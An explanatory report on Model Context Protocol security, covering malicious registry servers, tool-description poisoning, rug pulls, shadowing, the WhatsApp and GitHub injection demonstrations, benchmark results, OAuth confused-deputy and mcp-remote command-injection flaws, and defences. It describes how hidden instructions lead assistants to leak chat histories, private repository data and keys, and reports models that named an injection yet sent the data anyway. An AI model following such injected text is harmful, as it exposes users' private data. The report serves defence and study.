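Many users find servers through registries, which are catalogues of available servers. OX Security's *The MCP Supply Chain Risk* reports that OX submitted a proof-of-concept malicious server to 11 registries. Nine accepted it without any review, and only GitHub's managed registry blocked it. OX's overview lists submitting malicious servers to registries as the fourth route of attack, in place of the hidden STDIO option. The test is good evidence that most of these registries checked very little. It does not measure how many people would have installed the server, and a listing with no reputation may attract few users.

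Stricter checks when a server is listed would have missed the Postmark copy, because its early versions were clean. A registry would have to examine every update, or the user's client would have to detect that an approved server had changed. The Security Interest Group is still discussing whether such a change should count as a new version, a reason to ask the user for approval again, or a security event.

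### Local tools that a web page can reach

A developer can also lose control of a machine through a tool that isn't malicious. MCP Inspector is the protocol project's program for testing servers. It has a page in the developer's browser and a *proxy*, a separate program that passes messages between the page and the server being tested. The proxy can also start the server, so it accepts STDIO commands.

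Versions of Anthropic's MCP Inspector before 0.14.1 did not check who had sent a command. Recorded Future's *Anthropic MCP Inspector* explains that the tool's proxy ran any STDIO command it received, so anyone who could reach it over a network could use it. Oligo Security's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector* (Lumelsky, 2025) reports that a malicious website could attack the proxy through the browser of a developer who visited the site, even if the attacker had no direct access to the network. A firewall that blocked outside connections would not have helped, because the browser and the proxy were on the same machine. OSV's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025) lists the flaw with a severity of 9.4 out of 10.

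A proxy can guard against this by requiring the testing page to send a secret token with each command. But if a malicious server can run a script inside the page, the script can steal the token and send the proxy an authenticated command, according to Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*. The guidance therefore recommends that proxies also isolate the programs they start.

The same guidance recommends STDIO for an ordinary local server, because only the client that started the server can then communicate with it. A web page may be able to reach a local HTTP server, so that server should require a token or use a channel that the operating system restricts. STDIO, the transport at the centre of OX's complaint, is therefore safer than HTTP against malicious websites.

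Remote servers can also endanger the user's machine, even though the host doesn't start them. *OpenCode Flaw Lets Malicious MCP Servers Execute Code During Sign-In* (The Hacker News, October 2026) reported a flaw, since patched, in the coding assistant OpenCode. When a developer began signing in, a malicious server could run code on Windows or on a Linux system inside Windows.

The MCP guidance describes one way such an attack can work. During sign-in, the server supplies a web address for the client to open. If the client opens it through a shell, the shell can run a command injected into the address. The guidance therefore forbids clients from using a shell to open these addresses and allows only ordinary web addresses.

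### What each safeguard stops

*Consent dialogs* stop an installation link from silently running a command. *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, July 2025) proposed requiring clients with one-click installation to show the command with all its arguments, warn that it may be dangerous and wait for approval. The protocol's maintainers adopted the rule. A careful user would probably reject a command that deletes files or sends a login key to an unknown address.

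Delimarsky acknowledges that users may approve malicious commands anyway and that attackers can make such commands look legitimate. A dialog shows the command but not the code it downloads, so `npx postmark-mcp` would have looked normal to someone installing the Postmark copy. The rule covers one-click installation, so it does not clearly apply to an assistant that edits the configuration file, as Windsurf's did. A dialog doesn't help in a web application like Langflow, where the attacker would be the one clicking "approve".

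*Version pinning* means naming an exact version in the configuration entry, such as `postmark-mcp@1.0.15`. Without a version number, `npx` may download the latest release. A user who had pinned version 1.0.15 would not have received the altered version. But pinning does not help if the chosen version is already malicious, and it may not cover the other packages that the server depends on. It also delays fixes. A Git server pinned to a version from before the December 2025 fixes would still have at least two of the three flaws that Cyata found.

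*Signing* lets a client check who published a package and whether anyone has altered it since. A client that required Postmark's signature would have rejected phanpak's copy from the start, but one that accepted any valid signature would have let it through, since phanpak could have signed the malicious version as easily as the 15 clean ones. OX proposed that registries require manifests signed by developers whose identity they have verified, which would at least make such a developer easier to trace. The protocol has no general requirement for this, and the Security Interest Group still lists unsigned packages as a concern.

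*Sandboxing* limits what a program can do after it starts, so it can help even when the user has approved a malicious command. The host might run the Git server in a container that holds only the web shop's files and has no network access. A planted command could then damage the shop project but could not read the developer's login keys or send data out. The container also enforces the boundary from outside the server, whereas `--repository` relies on the server's own code to enforce it. The MCP guidance recommends sandboxing but does not require it.

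Several companies rejected OX's reports because their products already run such commands in a sandbox. OX agrees that a sandbox can keep an attacker away from other customers' data, but points out that the attacker still gets free computing power, for example to mine cryptocurrency or relay traffic.

A sandbox also has to allow whatever the server needs for its job. An e-mail server needs access to the user's messages and a connection to the mail service. The extra line in `postmark-mcp` needed no other access, because it only added a recipient to messages that the server was already allowed to send.

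## Tool descriptions and results that act as instructions

The altered Postmark server stole e-mail with one line of code, but a malicious server can do the same with text alone. The model reads text the server's author wrote and may act on it using any other tool the user has connected. The server's program can be harmless, in which case sandboxing it does not prevent the attack.

### Two channels into the context

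Text from a server reaches the model through tool descriptions, which the host loads in advance, and through tool results, which the host adds after a call. An attacker who writes a tool description has to get the user to install the server, but the description can then influence the model even if it never calls that tool. Attackers can also put instructions in something a tool reads, such as a project's commit messages. This doesn't require a server of their own, but the instructions have no effect until the model fetches the text.

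Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) introduced the term *tool poisoning* for instructions hidden in a tool's description. The company, which develops security software for AI agents, built a tool that took two numbers and a side note as arguments. The tool's code only returned the correct sum, but its description contained instructions to read the user's MCP configuration file and private login key and copy both into the side note. In the code editor Cursor, the model read the files and sent them to the server. Cursor asked for approval but did not show the full arguments.

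The post also describes two variants. In a *rug pull*, the server's author changes a tool's description after the user has approved the tool. In *tool shadowing*, a description from one server alters how the model uses another server's tool. Invariant Labs showed this with a second number-adding tool. Its description made Cursor use a trusted e-mail server to send every e-mail to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient.

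| Attack | Where the attacker's text is | What the attacker needs | Could a user spot it at installation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned description | In the tool's own entry | A server that the user installs | Yes, if the host shows the whole entry |
| Rug pull | In a later version of the entry | A server that the user has already approved | No |
| Shadowing | In one tool's entry, about another server's tool | A server connected alongside a trusted one | Yes, if the host shows the whole entry |
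| Hostile result | In content that a clean tool returns | A way to write something the tool will read | No |

Microsoft's incident response team warned about rug pulls in guidance published on 30 June 2026 (TechRepublic, *Microsoft Flags MCP Tool Descriptions as Hidden AI Agent Attack Path*). In the team's scenario (The Hacker News, 2026), a company has approved a tool whose description later gains an instruction to attach the last thirty unpaid invoices to the next call. An analyst then asks a routine question about a supplier and gets a normal answer, while the tool sends the invoices to the attacker. Ordinary access controls would not flag this, because the analyst is allowed to read the invoices and the company has approved the connection to the server.

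### A changed description: the WhatsApp demonstration

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), published in April, combined a rug pull with shadowing. The attack ran as follows:

1. The user connects an assistant to a trusted WhatsApp server and to a second server, which offers a tool that returns a random fact. The user approves the tool after seeing a harmless description.
2. The second time this server starts, it returns a different description for the same tool. The host does not notify the user.
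3. The new description concerns the WhatsApp server's tool for sending messages. It gives a false technical reason for sending every message to the attacker's number with the user's chat history attached, and for not mentioning this to the user.
4. The user asks the assistant to send a message. The model calls the trusted WhatsApp tool with the attacker's number and the chat history as arguments.
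5. The host asks the user to approve the call. The dialog shows an unfamiliar phone number and what looks like a short greeting. The chat history is far to the right, where the user sees it only by scrolling.

The model never called the malicious tool, so a record of tool calls would show only calls to the trusted server. WhatsApp's encryption didn't help either, because the message was sent from the user's own account.

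Two days later Invariant Labs added an experiment without a malicious server. The attacker sent the user a WhatsApp message containing similar instructions, which entered the context when the assistant listed recent chats. The original wording failed, but Cursor leaked the user's contacts once the researchers made the message resemble the end of a record in the tool's output. They found this somewhat harder than poisoning a description and suggested that training may lead models to give less weight to tool results. That explanation is plausible, but it is based on experience with one host.

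### A hostile result: the GitHub demonstration

In May 2025 Invariant Labs attacked GitHub's official server, which can read a user's repositories and propose changes to them. *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a user with several private repositories and a public one containing a simple game. Anyone can open an *issue*, a bug report or request, on a public repository. The attacker used one to request more information about the game's author, gathered from the author's other projects.

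The user then asked Claude 4 Opus, in the Claude Desktop application, to look at the open issues. The model fetched the list and read the attacker's request. It read the private repositories and opened a *pull request* (a proposed change) on the public repository. The pull request, also public, contained the name of a private project, the user's salary, and their plan to move to South America.

The server's code worked correctly, and its tool descriptions contained no malicious instructions. According to Invariant Labs, GitHub could not have fixed the problem by patching the server alone, because the server could not distinguish calls prompted by the user from calls prompted by the issue's author. GitHub's server provided all three parts of what Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, calls a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send data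 out.

In August 2025, GitHub began scanning tool calls on public repositories for secrets such as access tokens (GitHub, 2025). This blocks a common way of stealing credentials, but the scan would probably have let this pull request through, because salaries and plans to move house are not credentials.

### Seven hosts compared

In November 2025, Huang, Huang and colleagues tested four poisoned tools on seven hosts, which they call clients. They published the results in March 2026 in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*. The first tool was a near-copy of Invariant Labs' number-adding tool. The second claimed priority over all other tools so that it could log the user's activity. The third had the model produce a link with a hidden destination, and the fourth had it download and run a script. "Partial" means that the attack ran with warnings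 or limits.

| Host and version | Model | Reading files | Logging | Phishing link | Remote script |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop 0.14.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Safe | Partial | Safe | Safe |
| Cursor 1.6.45 | Several, on default setting | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Cline 3.34.0 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok Code Fast 1 | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Continue 1.2.10 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Safe | Safe | Partial | Safe |
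| Gemini CLI 0.9.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Claude Code 2.0.25 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Langflow 1.7 | Claude Opus 4 | Partial | Partial | Safe | Partial |

In the study's headline result, attack success rates ranged from 0% on Claude Desktop to 100% on Cursor. The study tested only four attacks per host, so each attack accounts for 25 percentage points. The 0% counts only full successes, and by that standard Continue, Gemini CLI, Claude Code and Langflow also score 0%. Cline scores 25%, although the study recommends it alongside Claude Desktop for security-sensitive work.

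Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model, but their test cannot separate the two. Cursor ran a mixture of models while most of its rivals ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the researchers attribute several safe results to refusals by the model. The best comparison is between Claude Desktop and Claude Code, which ran the same model. They differed on two attacks, and each did better on one. Some results are also weak evidence about poisoning. The phishing attack failed on Gemini CLI and Claude Code because they run in a terminal, where the researchers found that they could not produce the phishing links. Cursor and Cline ran the remote script when "explicitly instructed", so that result may partly measure obedience to the user.

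The finding about the hosts' own defences is firmer. Five of the seven hosts did not check tool descriptions at all, and the other two, Cline and Gemini CLI, checked them only partially.

### What the protocol adds to the risk

Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Breaking the Protocol*, argue that MCP itself makes injection more likely to succeed. Their analysis, published in January, covers the specification as of December 2024 and claims three weaknesses:

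- **Unverified capabilities.** A server declares which protocol features it uses, but nobody certifies the declaration. According to the paper, a server that declared only read access to data could later use other features.
- **Sampling without a marked origin.** *Sampling* lets a server ask the host's model to write something. The server can label its request as the user's words, and Claude Desktop, Cursor and Continue gave the user no sign of the difference.
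- **Trust that spreads between servers.** The outputs of all servers end up in one context with no record of their origin, so text from one can trigger calls to another.

The researchers measured the effect by running 847 attack scenarios on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. They adapted most of the scenarios from two existing benchmarks. They used servers for files, Git, databases and the messaging service Slack, plus a hostile server of their own. As a baseline, they gave the models equivalent tools through direct function calls. They then repeated the MCP tests with AttestMCP, their proposed extension to the protocol. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

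| Attack | Direct function calls | MCP | MCP with AttestMCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection through retrieved content | 31.2% | 47.8% | 18.4% |
| Manipulated tool response | 28.4% | 52.1% | 14.2% |
| Spread from one server to another | 19.7% | 61.3% | 8.7% |
| Injection through sampling | Not applicable | 67.2% | 11.3% |
| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% | 12.4% |

The paper summarises the difference between the first two columns as 23–41%, but these figures are percentage points, and the smallest increase in the results is 16.6 points. The rise in attacks that spread between servers is easy to explain, since a hostile server gains more targets as the user connects more servers. With one hostile server among five, 78.3% of attacks succeeded. It is less clear why MCP would make a model more likely to follow instructions in an ordinary tool result. The model receives only the text that the host builds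 from the protocol's messages, so the layout of that text in the test may explain part of the rise.

AttestMCP gives each server a signed certificate listing its permitted capabilities. It authenticates the sender of each message with a cryptographic code and labels sampling requests with the server they came from. It also blocks replayed messages and requires the user's permission before data moves from one server to another. These measures add a median of 8.3 milliseconds per message, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes to answer.

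The fall from 52.8% to 12.4% is large, but the paper's own figures cast doubt on how much of it users would get. In a separate test of isolation, 31.7% of cross-server attacks succeeded when the user was asked about each flow between servers, and 8.7% succeeded when such flows were forbidden. AttestMCP is supposed to ask the user by default, yet its result for these attacks is also 8.7%. The evaluation may have forbidden these flows instead, a setting in which the assistant completed only 61.8% of its tasks, compared with 94.2% without isolation. The results also assume that users read every permission request carefully, and nobody tried to design attacks to get around AttestMCP.

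### Resistance in current models

All three models in that experiment date from 2024. In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli tested 18 newer and older models with 45 attack scenarios, mostly poisoned descriptions (*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, 2026). Each run gave a model a harmless request, a normal server with five tools, a malicious server and a folder containing a planted secret. An attempt counted as successful if the model made a tool call that advanced the attack, such as one containing the attacker's address, or if a request reached a web server standing in for the attacker's.

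Overall, 22.9% of attacks succeeded. Only 12% of the successes delivered the secret to the stand-in server, but this understates the danger. In many of the others the model sent its call to one of the malicious server's own tools, which recorded the call without forwarding it. The models differed enormously:

| Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
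| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

The software around the model made much less difference. Shaikh and Montaruli ran the scenarios through eleven *frameworks*, the libraries developers use to build agents, and through OpenAI's interface without a framework. Nine of these twelve set-ups had overall attack success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, and none deliberately checked tool descriptions. Pydantic AI did better, at 16.6%, because it refuses to load two tools with the same name, which blocked scenarios that imitated a trusted tool. These results count against the conclusion that the client matters more than the model, although frameworks lack the warnings and approval dialogs that a finished product can have.

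MCPTox, an earlier benchmark based on 45 real MCP servers, found that 20 agent set-ups generally failed and that more capable models were often easier to exploit, according to a summary in *Weighing the Envelope* (2026). The 2026 results only partly fit that pattern. Anthropic's newer models are far more resistant than its older ones, while Mistral Large 3 is twice as vulnerable as its predecessor. These differences are more likely due to each company's training against injection than to capability. Some of the resistance may come from having seen similar attacks in training, since the scenarios build on published techniques.

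A model can recognise an attack and still carry it out. In four of the ten successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, the model called the instruction a prompt injection and then sent the data anyway. A monitor that looked only for such remarks would have counted these runs as refusals.

Shaikh and Montaruli didn't let an attacker revise a failed attempt, and repeated attacks used to succeed more often than single ones. In a test by the security company Gray Swan, a single strong attack broke through Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases, but ten attempts succeeded in 33.6% and a hundred in 63%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The setting also mattered. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.5's successor, Opus 4.6, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment in February 2026. When the model operated a graphical interface, 200 attempts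 broke through 78.6% of the time without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them.

Later models resist injection much better. After 15 attempts in a Gray Swan test, attackers succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 5.5% of cases, Fable 5 in 2.8% and Opus 5 in 2.0%, The Decoder reports. Opus 5 also resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. In a September 2026 report on the testing of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic described the model as its most robust yet on an external benchmark of injection through outside content. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) dates those models to 9 November, so the Fable 5 results are already two versions behind.

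OpenAI's August 2026 figures for GPT-5.6 show that text arriving through tools is much harder to defend against than text written by the user. About 0.05% of attacks written by a user succeeded against the Sol version, compared with 3.77% of those hidden in e-mails, web pages, tool responses and similar material, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The companies used different attacks, so their rates can't be used to rank the models.

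Rates this low make an untargeted attack on one user unlikely to work, but an attacker who can reach many users has a better chance of succeeding with some of them. When Shaikh and Montaruli repeated their whole experiment, 93.5% of the combinations of framework, model and scenario gave the same result. An attacker can therefore test wordings in private, on their own copy of the host, and expect one that works there to work on most similar set-ups.

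### Approvals, filters and signatures

When Shaikh and Montaruli reported that a server could change its descriptions after approval, MCP's SDK maintainers replied that the host's review of tool calls, through *approval prompts*, guards against this. These prompts do let an attentive user stop a message to a strange number, but they show only the call and its arguments, not the text that caused it. Huang and colleagues found that even Claude Desktop and Cline made users scroll sideways to see long values in full. Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching, which would have let the GitHub attack run without interruption.

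When the user first approves a tool, the host can store a *hash*, a short fingerprint computed from the tool's description and schema, and ask for approval again if the hash changes. Invariant Labs proposed such pinning in April 2025, and it would have exposed the WhatsApp server's switch on its second launch. The check takes little compute and doesn't require judging what the text means. Like version pinning, it does not help if the approved text was already malicious, and users of a server that updates often would learn to click through the warnings.

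*Text filters* check the wording of tool descriptions. Shaikh and Montaruli built one that looked for instruction-like phrases, encoded text and unusual length. It rejected 20 of their 45 attack scenarios and wrongly flagged nine of 125 harmless descriptions. Six of those nine only named a related tool, as helpful descriptions often do. Attacks that the filter missed were phrased as company policy, written in another language or placed outside the description. Wording in Chinese or German that presented the theft as a compliance step was among the most effective, succeeding 66% of the time. A filter is useful against crude attacks, but an attacker can test new wording against it until something passes.

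Filtering tool results is even harder, because bug reports, e-mails and manuals contain many legitimate instructions. Invariant Labs reports that many off-the-shelf injection detectors missed the GitHub attack, in which the malicious issue looked like an ordinary request to improve the project's documentation.

*Training* can work on both channels and on wording that no filter anticipates, but the user cannot inspect it, and it can change with any model update. Instructions from the host add a little protection. In Maloyan and Namiot's tests, telling the model never to pass data between servers without the user's confirmation lowered the success rate of cross-server attacks from 61.3% to 47.2%.

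*Signed descriptions*, like signed packages, show who wrote them but not whether they are harmless. The author of the random-fact tool could have signed both versions. Maloyan and Namiot acknowledge that AttestMCP's certificates have the same limit, because a properly certified server can still supply malicious text.

TRUSTDESC, a proposal summarised in *Weighing the Envelope*, generates a tool's description from its code instead of trusting the one its author wrote. This would probably have stopped the WhatsApp attack, since nothing in the code of a random-fact program concerns sending messages. But the host needs the code, and the operator of a remote server does not have to disclose it.

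None of this authenticates what a tool returns. Even if GitHub signed every list of issues it sends, the signature on a list containing the attacker's issue would be valid, because the issue really was on GitHub. Maloyan and Namiot attribute most of the attacks that still succeed under AttestMCP to content of this kind. Invariant Labs' main remedy for the GitHub attack was to limit the assistant to one repository per session, so that a model that had read the public issues could not then open the private repositories, even if the hostile issue went undetected.

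## Credentials, tokens and borrowed authority

The GitHub attack reached the user's private repositories because the server's credentials for the account covered them as well as the public one.

### How a remote server gets access to an account

Suppose the developer of the web shop keeps invoices with an online storage company and wants the assistant to read them through the company's remote MCP server. The developer could give the editor the account's password, but the editor could then do anything the developer can. MCP instead uses OAuth, the standard by which websites request limited access to a person's account elsewhere. The client receives an *access token*, a string that it attaches to every request. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the sequence, which in outline runs as follows:

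1. The client sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and points the client to an *authorization server*, the system that logs users in and issues tokens.
2. The client identifies itself to the authorization server and opens a login page in the developer's browser.
3. The developer logs in and approves the access. The authorization server sends the browser to the client's *redirect address* with an *authorization code* attached.
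4. The client exchanges the code for an access token.

An attacker may be able to intercept the code as it passes through the browser, so MCP clients must use a protection called PKCE. The client generates a secret for each login, sends only a value computed from it in step 2, and sends the secret in step 4. An attacker who steals the code cannot exchange it for a token without the secret.

A token has *scopes*, which list what its holder may do, such as `files:read` or `files:write`. It also has an *audience*, the server it is meant for. The client specifies that server when it requests the token, and the server must reject tokens meant for any other server. But a thief who copies a valid token can use it at the intended server just as the client does.

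Under the specification, local servers that use the STDIO transport take credentials from their environment instead of following this procedure. The environment consists of settings that the host passes to the server process at start-up. The credentials are often keys that the user created on a service's website, with whatever permissions the user chose there.

### Why broad scopes make small errors expensive

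If the developer's token has only the scope `files:read`, a hostile note in an invoice might make the model read the wrong file, but it cannot make the server delete one. With `files:*`, which covers every file operation, the same note could cause every file in the account to be deleted. The protocol's security guidance gives the example of a leaked token with the scopes `files:*`, `db:*` and `admin:*`. Anyone who finds it in a log can use the files, the database and the administrative functions, and the user cannot cancel it without interrupting every task that depends on it.

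The specification's approach is to start with few scopes and add more when needed. The first time the assistant tries to change an invoice, the server rejects the request and identifies `files:write` as the missing scope. The client then sends the developer back to the authorization server to approve it.

Two other rules weaken this arrangement. First, if the server's initial refusal doesn't name a scope, the client requests every scope on the server's published list. Model Context Protocol argues that a general-purpose client cannot know which scopes a particular server needs. The list is supposed to be minimal, but the same guidance describes publishing all possible scopes as a common mistake. Second, whenever the client requests an additional scope, it also requests the ones it already had, so that earlier tasks keep working. A connection that the developer uses for months therefore tends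 to gain permissions and rarely loses any.

### The confused deputy attack on proxy servers

Some remote servers are *proxy servers*, which receive requests from the MCP client and act as clients of another company's service. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, found that of the 119 servers they tested closely, 81 relied on another service in this way.

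The protocol's guidance describes an attack that works on a proxy only under four conditions. The proxy identifies itself to the service it connects to with one fixed client ID for all users. It lets any program register as a new client automatically, a feature called *dynamic client registration*. The other service stores a cookie in the user's browser after the first approval, and the proxy does not ask for the user's consent to each new client.

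If an independent company ran the server for the developer's storage account, the attack would go like this:

1. The developer connects the editor through the proxy and approves the access on the storage company's consent page. The approval is for the proxy's fixed ID, because the storage company knows nothing about the editor.
2. The storage company saves a cookie in the developer's browser that records this consent.
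3. The attacker registers a new client with the proxy and gives a website under the attacker's control as its redirect address.
4. The attacker sends the developer a link that starts a login for the new client.
5. The developer clicks it. The proxy forwards the browser to the storage company under the usual fixed ID, and the storage company finds the cookie and skips its consent page.
6. The login returns to the proxy, which sends an authorization code for the new client to the attacker's website.
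7. The attacker exchanges the code for an access token and can now reach the developer's files through the proxy.

The storage company was right that the developer had approved the proxy, but the developer had never approved the attacker's client. PKCE does not help, because the attacker created the login request and so knows its secret. Comparing the redirect address with the registered one does not help either, because the attacker registered that address.

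*Per-client consent* stops the attack at step 5. Before forwarding the browser, the proxy must check whether this user has approved this client. If not, it must show its own consent page with the client's name, the scopes it wants and its redirect address. The attacker can choose a familiar name, so the redirect address is a better clue to the client's identity. In 72 of the 119 servers that Zhou and colleagues tested, the login flow did not show the redirect address.

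An attacker can also redirect a code by altering an honest client's login. Zhou and colleagues examined a database management proxy that put the final return address in the link that sent the browser to the other service. The proxy then used whatever address came back without checking it. An attacker could edit the address, send the link to a user and receive the user's code. The researchers confirmed this flaw in seven servers. A proxy can avoid it by storing the address and putting only a random reference in the link.

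### Token passthrough

The proxy's developer could avoid this second login by having the proxy accept the storage company's token from the editor and forward it unchanged. This is called *token passthrough*, and the Model Context Protocol forbids it. Under its *Authorization Security Considerations*, a server must accept only tokens meant for itself and use a separate token for any other service it calls.

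The ban matters because the user may connect to a malicious server, which then receives a token with every request. If other servers don't check the token's audience, the malicious server's operator can present the token to them and act as the user. Passthrough also makes an attack harder to investigate, since the storage company's logs may show the proxy's requests as coming from a different program. The company's limits on the proxy may fail for the same reason.

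### Attacks during sign-in

A client handles several addresses from the server before the user logs in. The server's first refusal can contain the address of a document, the document gives the address of an authorization server, and that server publishes the addresses for logging in and exchanging codes. A malicious server can put an internal address in any of these places and have the client request it. This is the same server-side request forgery that affects web-fetching tools, but the attacker does not need to influence a model.

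The damage depends on where the client runs. A client on a company's cloud machine could expose the machine's credentials, as MarkItDown could, if it returns part of the response in an error message. The guidance recommends that clients require encrypted connections, in addition to the address and redirect checks that web-fetching tools need. A company can also send these requests through a separate gateway that refuses internal destinations.

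The protocol's replacement for dynamic registration creates the same risk for authorization servers. Under the newer method, a client's ID is the web address of a *client metadata document* that describes the client, and the authorization server downloads the document. An attacker can supply an internal address as the ID.

The login address is also dangerous because the client opens it on the user's machine. In July 2025 the software-security company JFrog disclosed a flaw, CVE-2025-6514, in `mcp-remote`, a program that lets hosts limited to local servers connect to remote ones. JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) explains how a malicious server could use the flaw to run commands on the user's computer.

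The user only had to add the server's address to the host's configuration. When `mcp-remote` connected, the server requested a login and supplied a crafted login address. `mcp-remote` passed this address to a library for opening web pages, which on Windows built a PowerShell command from it. PowerShell ran whatever was inside `$(...)` in the address. At first, JFrog's researchers could only start programs without arguments, because the address parser encoded every space. They got round this by replacing `https` with an invented prefix, which stopped the parser from encoding spaces.

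On macOS and Linux the library did not use a shell, so JFrog could start programs but had little control over their arguments. The flaw affected versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 and scored 9.6 out of 10 for severity. An attacker on the same local network could also exploit it if the connection to a legitimate server was unencrypted. Version 0.1.16 fixed it.

The protocol bars clients from opening login addresses through a shell and restricts those addresses to ordinary web addresses. Clients need both rules. Checking that an address begins with `http` would have blocked JFrog's final exploit but not an earlier version, which placed a command inside an address with that prefix.

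### How the authorization rules changed

MCP began as a way to connect programs on one machine, and its first version did not require remote servers to authenticate anyone. The table draws on Zhou and colleagues for the versions up to November 2025 and on the protocol's changelog for the latest version.

| Version | Main changes to authorization |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | No authentication requirements for remote servers |
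| March 2025 | OAuth 2.1 with PKCE for HTTP connections; dynamic client registration recommended |
| June 2025 | Servers announce their authorization server; clients name the server a token is for; servers check the audience |
| November 2025 | Client metadata documents preferred; dynamic registration kept as a fallback |
| July 2026 | Clients check which authorization server a response came from and never reuse credentials with another one; dynamic registration deprecated |

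The first July 2026 change counters the *mix-up attack*. A host with many connections deals with many authorization servers, and an attacker may run one of them. The attacker tries to make the client send that server a code issued by an honest one. PKCE fails here because the client sends its secret along with the code. Under the new rule, the client records which authorization server should respond and compares this with the `iss` field in the response. However, the field is only recommended for authorization servers. If an honest server neither sends it nor announces support for it, the client skips the check. The maintainers expect a later version to require the field.

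Accounts differ on whether authorization is compulsory. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) reports that the July revision "mandates OAuth 2.1". The article summarises *The New MCP Specification*, in which Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri of the internet company Akamai write that the update forces a move to strict OAuth requirements. Zhou and colleagues describe OAuth as mandatory from March 2025.

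Under the July 2026 specification, the current version, "Authorization is **OPTIONAL** for MCP implementations." HTTP servers that support it should follow the OAuth rules, and STDIO servers should not. The press accounts are close to correct for a server that supports authorization, since its authorization server must implement OAuth 2.1 and its clients must use PKCE. But a remote server that requires no authorization can still conform to the protocol. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) likewise only recommends authentication for all connections. That makes sense for a server that offers public documentation, but it leaves the decision to each operator.

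### Servers without authentication

Many operators run MCP servers without authentication, either by choice or by oversight. Zhou and colleagues used two search engines for internet-connected machines to find 28,715 possible MCP servers, then contacted each one. Of the 7,973 that were live, 40.55% let anyone use their tools, 29% relied on fixed tokens or keys, and 30.45% used OAuth.

The researchers looked at a random sample of the open servers. Most were tests or demonstrations without apparent sensitive data, so the 40.55% overstates how many servers put data at risk. But one gave access to a company's internal customer database because its operator had left out authentication by mistake. Anyone who connected could search more than 5,000 records with names, e-mail addresses, phone numbers and street addresses.

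The servers that used OAuth had problems of their own. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 of them and found at least one flaw in every one. The most common were these:

| Flaw | Servers affected, out of 119 |
|---|---|
| Anyone can register a client with any redirect address | 114 |
| The server accepts logins without PKCE or with a weak form of it | 81 |
| The login flow does not show the redirect address | 72 |
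| The server does not properly compare the redirect address with the registered one | 28 |

The "every server" finding is less serious than it sounds. All 119 servers in the sample supported dynamic registration, and the researchers had to exclude 316 others because of strict company access controls, so the sample leaves out many of the better-protected servers. Accepting any redirect address is also close to what open registration means, and an attacker still has to get a user to follow a link and complete a login.

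The flaws are more serious in combination. One server accepted both altered redirect addresses and logins without PKCE. If a user approved a login through the attacker's link, the attacker received the authorization code and could exchange it for an access token without a secret, and so gain access to the user's documents and projects.

OAuth flaws are also common outside MCP. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier test of 100 ordinary OAuth providers, which found that 97 left at least one known threat unaddressed. Weakening PKCE worked against 43% of the providers that supported it, compared with 68% of the MCP servers. The samples differ, but MCP servers may be more vulnerable to this attack.

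### State that belongs to somebody

Before July 2026, a remote server could give a client a session identifier to send with each message. Zavodchik and colleagues point out that an attacker who obtained one could impersonate the user. The July 2026 revision removed these sessions, so the attack no longer works on servers that have dropped support for older versions. The revision also changed when a server may ask the user for input, from any time to only while it is working on a request from the client.

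Developers now have to protect the identifiers that replaced sessions, such as the `basket_id` in the maintainers' example of a shopping server. If the identifiers are consecutive numbers and the server checks nothing else, any customer can open another customer's basket by changing a digit. Kale describes such an identifier as a valid credential and adds that, because it is text in the conversation, an attacker can use prompt injection to read it or plant a different one.

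A `basket_id` is a credential only if the server treats it as one, which the protocol's guidance forbids. The guidance recommends random identifiers that expire, stored with the user's identity from the verified token so that the server can check ownership. A stolen `basket_id` then fails because the thief's token belongs to a different user, and a planted one fails for the same reason when the victim's assistant presents it. But the check cannot stop an injected instruction from making the developer's assistant empty the developer's own basket, because the token and the identifier belong to the same user.

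The server may also hand the client a record of unfinished work. The release-candidate announcement from Model Context Protocol gives the example of a server that asks the user to confirm the deletion of three files and sends a field named `requestState`, which the client returns with the answer. This field is a lightly encoded, unsigned list of the three files, so a client could put other files in the list before returning it. Zavodchik and colleagues note that the specification tells developers to verify such data but does not standardise how. A server can sign the record, but even then it should check that the user is allowed to delete each file. It should be equally careful with the `_meta` field, in which a client could claim to be an administrator of another company's account.

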